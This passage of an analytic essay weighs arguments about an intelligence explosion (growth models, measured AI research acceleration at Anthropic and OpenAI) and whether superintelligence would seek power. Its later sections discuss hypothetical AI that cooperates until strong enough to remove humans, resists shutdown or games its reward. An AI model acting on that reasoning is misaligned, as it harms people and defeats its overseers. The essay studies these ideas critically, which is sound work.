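Chalmers's restated argument requires only a capacity *G* that amplifies itself, such as skill at AI research, and some link between *G* and the other abilities people care about. Even if Pinker is right that intelligence is a bundle of mechanisms, an intelligence explosion might begin with one of them.

Models that are better at programming are usually better at other things too, but this common factor doesn't prove that improving one skill improves the others. If the correlation exists because more training improves everything, then, as in the shoe-size example, changing one variable need not change the other. A machine that becomes a better programmer by practising programming need not become a better negotiator. Alexander's observation that models often gained skills nobody had specifically trained is better evidence of a link, because it shows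 that learning from a broad range of text has broad effects, though it doesn't show that learning to do AI research would have them too.

If *G* were only loosely linked to other abilities, it would have to increase a great deal to improve them substantially. For example, if every doubling of programming ability raised scientific ability by 5%, making a machine twice as good at science would take about fourteen doublings, or a roughly 19,000-fold increase in programming ability. Chalmers's conclusion would then hold only if programming ability could rise that far before levelling off.

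Chalmers noted that the link can also be indirect, because a machine might be able to build a system with abilities that the machine itself lacks. This works only if AI research can produce those abilities, and the ones that depend on slow experiments or human judgement would come more slowly. To rule this out, Pinker would have to show that some important abilities are beyond what AI research could produce. It isn't enough to say that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, because this is also true of humans, who have built machines that beat them at chess.

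## Whether AI that improves AI would speed up or slow down

An intelligence explosion requires machines that can do AI research, and each improvement must increase their research ability enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. Someone can agree that machines will one day design better machines and still expect progress to slow down, because researchers usually make the easy improvements first.

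### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad (2024) makes the most detailed philosophical case for this view in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and in control of human destiny.

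An intelligence explosion would require very fast growth. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most advocates of the idea therefore have in mind hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Such curves can fit past data well and still fail to predict what happens next. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to the world's population and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. On that date there were a little over eight billion people, and population growth had been slowing for more than half a century.

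Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, beginning with the burden of proof. Growth this fast and this sustained would be extraordinary, so he asks for correspondingly strong evidence. That is fair for the hypothesis as he defines it, but his definition excludes slower routes to superintelligence. Machines that became ten times as capable as the best human researchers over twenty years, at a steady or even a slowing rate, would far surpass people without meeting his definition. So his reasons, if convincing, count against an explosion but not necessarily against superintelligence.

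Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find, much as someone fishing in a pond catches the slow fish near the surface first and then waits longer and longer for each of the rest. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that cleverer researchers face the same problem, since the easy ideas have already been found.

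Bottlenecks are another reason to expect a slowdown. If engineers eliminated nine-tenths of a program's running time but couldn't reduce the rest, the program would run only ten times faster. Better AI hardware also needs mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times quicker overnight. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But these are mostly limits on chips, and they don't indicate how much better the software on existing chips could become.

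Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

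The second half of this argument depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. Steady growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in odds, much as equal steps on Epoch's index multiply the odds of success on a test. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that has grown exponentially, and METR has since published one. Between 2019 and early 2025, the length of the tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months. Task length does not measure intelligence either, and Naam disputes how well METR's result carries over to everyday work.

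The computer scientist Toby Walsh had made some of the same points in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He expected machines to reach and even pass human intelligence, but he did not expect runaway improvement to follow. He argued that making a dog think faster would not teach it chess, and that there is no particular reason for rapid improvement to begin at the human level. He added that for some problems the work doubles with every item added, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. His most relevant point here is that being good at tasks is different from being good at improving one's own abilities. That point was strong when no machine could do AI research, but it is somewhat weaker now that AI writes much of the code for new AI systems.

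### The defences by Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers argued that design ability grows in proportion to intelligence by contrasting Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. A sceptic can accept that returns to intelligence were high in the 1940s and still doubt that they remain so.

The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer. The example still fails if it is restricted to design ability, because Turing's machines designed nothing and his own design ability was far above average. Thorstad is right that this leaves the proportionality thesis without support, but he has not shown that the thesis is false.

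Thorstad then considers Bostrom's reasons for expecting a quick takeoff. He accepts that more reading, more hardware and refinements to the first brain emulation could bring rapid gains, but argues that the gains need not last long. He notes that humans already have the Library of Congress, and that it has helped them only to a point. Bostrom also suggests that a single insight may be missing, or that progress may suddenly accelerate once general reasoning is good enough. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions restate the hope behind the hypothesis without adding evidence.

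Thorstad's last objection is that the effort to improve machines has grown over time, whereas Bostrom's hyperbolic model assumes it stayed roughly constant while their capacity doubled every eighteen months. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb report that doubling the density of a chip took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

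Thorstad is right about the effort. But if AI systems did the research, the effort would grow too, and progress would speed up or slow down depending on whether the effort grew faster than the difficulty.

### The returns to research

Economists compare the two with a simple model. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, for instance how much work it gets out of a given set of chips, and let *L* be the amount of research effort. Then

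growth rate of *A* = *c* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does the research, so that *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Each time the software doubles in quality, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the extra difficulty divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. If *r* is less than 1, progress continues but slows down.

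With β = 1, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last if *r* is 0.7, because 2^0.3 is 1.23, and about 13% less time if *r* is 1.2. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Years to improve a thousandfold | Years to improve a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52% longer | 122 | about 7,900 |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 30 | 273 |
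| 1 | the same | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 3.6 | 84% shorter | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When *r* is 1.2, infinitely many doublings take only 7.7 years in total, so the model reaches infinite software quality in that time. Real software can't, because every task has some best possible program, and *r* must fall below 1 as researchers approach it. Thorstad's physical limits therefore belong in the model, but they determine where growth stops, not whether it begins. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. If the best possible software is a thousand times better than today's, growth at *r* = 1.2 would last nearly six years before reaching the limit.

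The value of *r* also doesn't determine how fast progress is at the start. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers and its software's first doubling took a month instead of a year, the software would improve a thousandfold in two and a half years even at *r* = 0.7. This would feel like an explosion to people at the time, but it would not be one in Thorstad's sense, because each doubling would be slower than the one before.

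### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from a technology's history. If the technology has improved at a steady rate, growing research effort must have exactly cancelled growing difficulty, and *r* equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort.

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Chip density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or more than 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold. Chips are Thorstad's main example of ideas becoming harder to find, yet their returns would have been high enough for growth to accelerate if the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors. Across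 the whole US economy, by contrast, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 after the 1930s, and the economists' estimates imply an *r* of only about 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, so we can't tell from that alone whether growth would accelerate.

Thorstad can answer that a machine with twice as many transistors is not twice as good a researcher. This is a good reply about chips, but it works less well for software, because a company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher on the chips it already has. Research effort then doubles even if no copy is cleverer than before.

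Estimates for software are close to the threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used such evidence to answer the worry about diminishing returns. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden took 1.2 as their middle estimate for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They ran a simulation many times with different values and concluded that full automation of AI research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

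The estimates span the whole table, from 14 months to 122 years for a thousandfold improvement. So they make an explosion a serious possibility but are much too uncertain to support a confident forecast either way.

Past data may also overstate how much software would improve during a software intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some techniques help much only in large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient. Companies have been enlarging their runs every year, so part of the apparent improvement in software comes from having more chips. During an explosion the number of chips would hardly change, so that part of the gain would disappear.

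Davidson thinks the bias is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. But a modest correction could change the answer from speeding up to slowing down. In another of the invented examples, a year's progress looks like a gain of about 3.3 times at the newer, larger scale but only 2.5 times at the older one. A correction of that size would lower an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

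### Whether research can speed up without more chips

AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments, and experiments need chips. An army of automated researchers might simply form a queue. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that the pace of AI research is roughly proportional to

(speed of researchers' work)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

On this formula, making the researchers ten times as fast with the same chips would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, and making them a hundred times as fast would make it 12.6 times as fast. A shortage of chips can also determine whether there is an explosion. If *L* in the growth model stands for both researchers and chips, and only the researchers multiply, an explosion requires *r* to exceed about 1.8 instead of 1. But better software eases the shortage, because many experiments then need less computing power.

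Greenblatt's formula assumes that researchers can make up for a shortage of chips to a moderate degree. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this degree, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Extra researchers can largely replace missing chips if the elasticity is above 1, but are useless without more chips if it is zero. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries.

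When they counted all research computing power equally, they estimated an elasticity of about 2.6, which would allow an explosion on existing chips. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest current models, so that a given set of chips can run fewer experiments each year as models grow, the estimate was about zero, which would rule an explosion out. Their data cover only four companies over a decade, which is too little to show which assumption is right. The answer depends on how often researchers can test an idea on a small model and trust the result on a large one, and a better researcher might be able to do that more often.

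Recent history gives some support to the view that software can improve without ever larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithms have contributed more than computing power to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, many took far fewer. The same article reports Kaplan's comparison of three versions of Claude Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The difference came from the later stage, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards.

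OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's models hardly improved at predicting text in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they became far more useful. Since then they have started to improve at it again. This partly fits Thorstad's fishing pond analogy, because one method did stop yielding much. But researchers found another method that worked, and later returned to the first with better techniques.

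Chips remain important. Practice with rewards also takes computing power, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. Even forecasters who expect an explosion think chips affect when it will happen. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that the explosion would come a year later if, from January 2027, companies spent no more than 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable.

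Experiments take time as well as chips. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models researchers who test one hypothesis after another. The more intelligent a researcher is, the more often they pick the most promising hypothesis rather than a random one, but each test takes just as long. In the model, a researcher who always picks the most promising hypothesis can be at most ten times as fast as one who does so a tenth of the time. Even the perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish with physical experiments, compared with 9.4 with digital ones.

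The tenfold ceiling is less informative than it looks because it depends on Luuk's assumption that an ordinary researcher picks the best hypothesis one time in ten. If the rate is one in a thousand, the ceiling is a thousandfold. The distinction between physical and digital tests is more useful. AI research is mostly digital, as Luuk acknowledges, so the testing bottleneck would slow an AI trying to invent new materials or medicines much more than one trying to improve its own software.

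### Faster tasks and faster progress

The strongest claims about AI speeding up AI research concern particular tasks, and the speedup in overall progress is considerably smaller. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure might mean, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with the analysis. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, then in a standard economic model their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers must have moved time away from coding, so AI must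 have made coding more than eight times as fast to produce so much code. The larger speedup almost cancels out the effect of the poor substitution. Greenblatt's formula, which also accounts for chips, converts the 2.8-fold gain for researchers into a gain of about 1.8 times for research as a whole.

Even 1.8 could be too high. AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. If its code is 1.83 times as long, Kwa's uncertain central estimate, the researchers' gain falls to about double. They may also be producing a lot of code that is nice to have but barely useful. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who now build web pages to display their results and diagrams of how their projects fit together, which nobody would have bothered to write by hand. But 1.8 could also be too low, since AI helps with reading, writing and planning as well.

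Asking people how much faster they work is not a reliable alternative. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, but METR (2026) reported in February that the trial was hard to repeat because developers had become reluctant to offer tasks that they might have to do without AI.

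### Measurements at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's investigation of Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts forward, tried to measure progress directly. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of METR's roughly 100-page report. The researchers spent eleven weeks on it, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen staff members.

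Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see in the models Anthropic has released. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

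METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to the figure Kwa's method gave for an earlier period. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are rough. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own reservations: the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

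By contrast, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

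OpenAI's data show an even wider gap between activity and progress. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that the company had an automated "research intern" but that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments. A second OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gave more detail in November, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarises it. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing the software that runs finished models. Agent work per researcher grew elevenfold.

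OpenAI's scores on its internal version of the Epoch index have risen at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch found for the industry. Much of that period came before the surge in agent use, so its full effect may not show in the scores yet.

In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the typical respondent would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep their best coding agents for three months. By Greenblatt's formula, losing that many people would slow research by about 25%, and losing that much computing power would slow it by about 15%. This implies that the agents make a team between 1.2 and 1.3 times as fast. The question was hypothetical and the formula is only a guess, but the result is much closer to the change in OpenAI's index than to Anthropic's twelvefold figure.

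These measurements are good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence of an explosion, because a single speed-up is compatible with any value of *r*. A tool that doubled every researcher's pace but never improved again would double the rate of progress without accelerating it further. To estimate *r*, outsiders would need to compare the growth of research inputs with the growth of software efficiency inside a company, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

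### Models that cannot change themselves

In August 2026, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney raised another objection, that current AI systems can't improve themselves at all. A language model's abilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which its developers set during training and which then stay fixed. A model could write a brilliant analysis of its own weaknesses without getting better at anything. Bostrom has made the same point, that current systems can't keep learning on the job.

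This is true of each model, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require any machine to change itself. Good's argument was about machines that design better machines. A model with fixed weights can write the training software for its successor, choose the data and invent tasks for the successor to practise on. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, found a way to make one calculation in the training of Gemini 23% faster. That cut the total training time by only 1%, but it shows how one model can improve the training of the next.

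The objection is stronger when applied to what each model can contribute. Human researchers learn which ideas are worth trying partly by watching their earlier ideas fail. A model can read notes on past experiments, and its developers can train the next model on records of its work, but neither is the same as years of experience. OpenAI's researchers still rated themselves above the models at choosing promising directions, and said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one of them was not at all sure that the human advantage would last.

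Having to train a new model for each round of improvement also limits the speed. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly one every six weeks. With gains of 10% per model, a hundredfold improvement would take 49 generations, or about six years. To achieve it within a year, each model would have to be almost 80% better than the one before. Training runs that last weeks are therefore hard to reconcile with Bostrom's fast takeoff, which would take days at most, though not with his moderate one. A system that could learn continually would not have to wait for the next training run.

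## Whether a superintelligence would seek power

Machines that far surpass people might still do the work their owners give them. Some people who expect very capable AI therefore reject only the last claim in the argument, that such systems would seek or gain power over humanity. The usual case for that claim rests on two theses that Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*.

### Danger without malice

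Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could be enormously intelligent in this sense and care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

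According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with different final goals seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists survival, resources, greater intelligence, better technology and keeping one's present goals, but he notes exceptions. An agent with a reliable adviser may not need to become more intelligent itself, and an agent among equally powerful rivals may find that expansion is not worthwhile. An agent may even change its own goals, for example so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

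Together, the theses describe how a superintelligence could be dangerous without malice. Suppose it wants only to calculate digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and people use land and electricity that it could use for those computers. People could also switch it off, so it would have a reason to remove them. While it was too weak to do so, it might have an equally good reason to cooperate. Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

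A goal without limit can also make a plan with a small chance of success attractive. Suppose the machine would get 10¹⁵ digits by cooperating and 10³⁰ by successfully taking over the solar system. Even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, attempting a takeover would yield 10²¹ digits on average, a million times as many as cooperating.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. It shows that we can't infer good goals from high intelligence, not that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people who defend the claim about possibility but then rely on the one about likelihood. To fill this gap, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith adds the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive enough to use. This premise is about engineering, and nobody can settle it by thinking about intelligence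 in general.

### Whether the wish to dominate comes with intelligence

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that the goals come from somewhere else. People compete for rank and territory because natural selection favoured ancestors who did so. Engineers design AI, so it needn't have any wish to rule. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same argument in 2019. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which he says are nearly as clever as people but have no wish to dominate because they don't live in groups.

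Bostrom can accept most of this. If goals come from somewhere other than intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is true, and he also warns against expecting humanlike passions in machines. But the danger he describes doesn't require a wish to dominate. He compares convergent goals to filing tax returns. Hardly anyone has a drive to file them, but people with very different aims do it to avoid trouble. The ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes in his November essay follows the same pattern. The superintelligence spends about three months covering the prairies with factories and solar panels, and kills the remaining people once they become "too much of an impediment".

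LeCun's better objection concerns the choice of goals. Stuart Russell often says that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. LeCun answered in 2019 that this reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

Bostrom had already considered limited goals. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, if nothing in its goals counted against doing so. But each check adds less certainty than the one before, so a small preference for leaving the world alone would be enough to stop it. However, engineers don't write such preferences directly into a language model. They reward some kinds of behaviour during training and then have to find out what the model has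 learned.

The objection from evolution is also weaker for machines that learn from people. Bostrom notes that a brain emulation might inherit the motives of the person it copies. Language models learn from human writing, which often expresses ambition. Mounk mentions a related worry that AI systems might pick up ideas about taking over the world from science fiction in their training data.

### Whether the argument uses two notions of intelligence

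In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon argue that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In their view, the first premise concerns general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human mental abilities, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one already has. If so, the conclusion that AI is dangerous doesn't follow, just as "banks lend money" and "rivers have banks" don't imply that rivers have something that lends money.

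Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that escaped human control would have to think like the general.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman program for the board game Go. People who fear a catastrophe suppose that the program could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

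In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that a superintelligence could consider changing its goal, but would judge any change by the goal it already had. A machine whose goal is more paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead, but it would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which would nearly always be its present one. He allows exceptions, such as a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the first machine changes its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine would then agree, because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

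Häggström seems right to conclude that both premises can refer to instrumental intelligence. Even the general's wider thinking serves the goal of winning the war. Understanding a value is also different from holding it. An atheist scholar can know exactly which foods Leviticus forbids and still eat them. Similarly, a machine could be better than any philosopher at working out what people consider wrong, without this affecting what it does. Müller and Cannon point out that people revise their goals after reflection. But people have many goals, including concern for others, and can criticise one in light of the rest. A machine with only one goal would have no other goals to judge it by.

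Häggström admits that his reply fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Even if they hold, people might not be safe. If the moral truth were that only the total amount of pleasure matters, a superintelligence might replace us with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

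Some also doubt that machines would protect their goals at all. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a machine could abandon the goal of making paperclips without being irrational, but it wouldn't necessarily adopt a kinder one.

Müller and Cannon still think highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

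### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **Goal realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they will probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

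Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow similarly explains in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars might help him, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because it would take too much of his time. And a machine that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay itself by acquiring advanced technology first.

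These examples show that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them. They are less reassuring about a superintelligence, which might gain power with less effort and less risk of failure. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say that gaining power has fewer drawbacks for a more intelligent agent without assuming something about its desires. He is right that drawbacks depend on desires, but a better planner would still fail less often. Thorstad's example depends instead on the agent having other values, so it is reassuring only if machines have them too.

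Thorstad thinks people have given too little reason to expect machines without such values. He accepts that training can produce goals its designers didn't intend. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed watering, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. But an unintended goal can be harmless, as it would be if a machine valued green tea slightly too highly. A catastrophe requires a much more extreme mistake, and Thorstad doubts that the failures of very simple agents are good evidence about systems that understand human morality.

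He asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do while carrying out a task. In another interview by Mounk, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that in some sense knows what its users want but does something else.

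### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021, the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. In a simplified case, a machine can either shut down or go into one of three rooms and stay there. If it is equally likely to rank these four outcomes in any order, it will prefer shutting down only a quarter of the time. With 99 rooms, that falls to 1%. Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind by considering all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different outcomes. They then conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

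Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. In the theorems, an agent's power is its ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so a machine devoted to saving whales would also seek power in this sense.

He also asks what would happen if engineers replaced the off switch with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless internal states that the machine can never leave. It might count sheep there, for example. If the machine can choose between three rooms and 97 ways of counting sheep, the same reasoning gives a 97% chance that it will prefer Dreamland. If this is correct, engineers have an easy way to remove the danger. A sensible machine might instead regard all 97 ways of counting sheep as much the same. But then the number of available outcomes is a poor guide to what it will choose, which also weakens the argument that it will avoid shutdown.

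Thorstad's last objection is that goals don't come from randomly reassigning values to outcomes. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the numbers describes a possible person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more possible criminals without making him any more likely to be one of them. The theorems can't show whether training machines is as reliable as a good upbringing.

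Gallow finds that an agent with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and towards having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concludes that the tendencies he does find only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the view that they would. He proves that agents with unknown goals tend to prefer more power in several natural senses, but also that no such sense ranks every pair of situations. For instance, an agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants to make the few good ones more likely. We can't always predict which kind of power an agent will choose without knowing something about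 its goals.

Near-absolute power is an exception, because it would let an agent bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and a failed attempt to take power leads to the worst. The attempt is then worthwhile if its probability of success is greater than the value the agent expects without it. An agent that expects 0.95 needs better than a 95% chance of success, while one that expects 0.1 needs just over 10%.

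Instrumental convergence is therefore most worrying if one machine has a good chance of overpowering everyone else. It predicts much less when many powerful agents restrain one another, so the earlier doubts about a fast takeoff matter here too. Tarsney isn't sure that training dangerous tendencies out of machines will be hard, but he points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough reason to worry.

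### Whether machines have to want anything

Gallow also asks why an intelligent machine would have desires at all, since most technology does its job without wanting to. Jerry Kaplan similarly rejects the idea that present AI systems have independent goals. He told Mounk that he would object whenever Mounk described AI as having intentions during their conversation.

In November 2026, an essay in The Hinternet argued that whether AI really wants things matters for predicting what it will do. The essay criticised Soares and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for dismissing the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a matter "between you and your dictionary". It accused AI "enthusiasts", including Soares and Yudkowsky, of first predicting that machines will develop malign intentions and then retreating to the position that intentions are irrelevant.

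Soares and Yudkowsky are right about what happens within a game of chess. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will try to protect its king without deciding whether it has wants. Whether it has wants matters more outside the game. A person desperate to win might bribe an opponent or guard the computer's power cable, but Stockfish will do neither, however well it plays. The essay is therefore right that we need to know more than how good a system is at its task.

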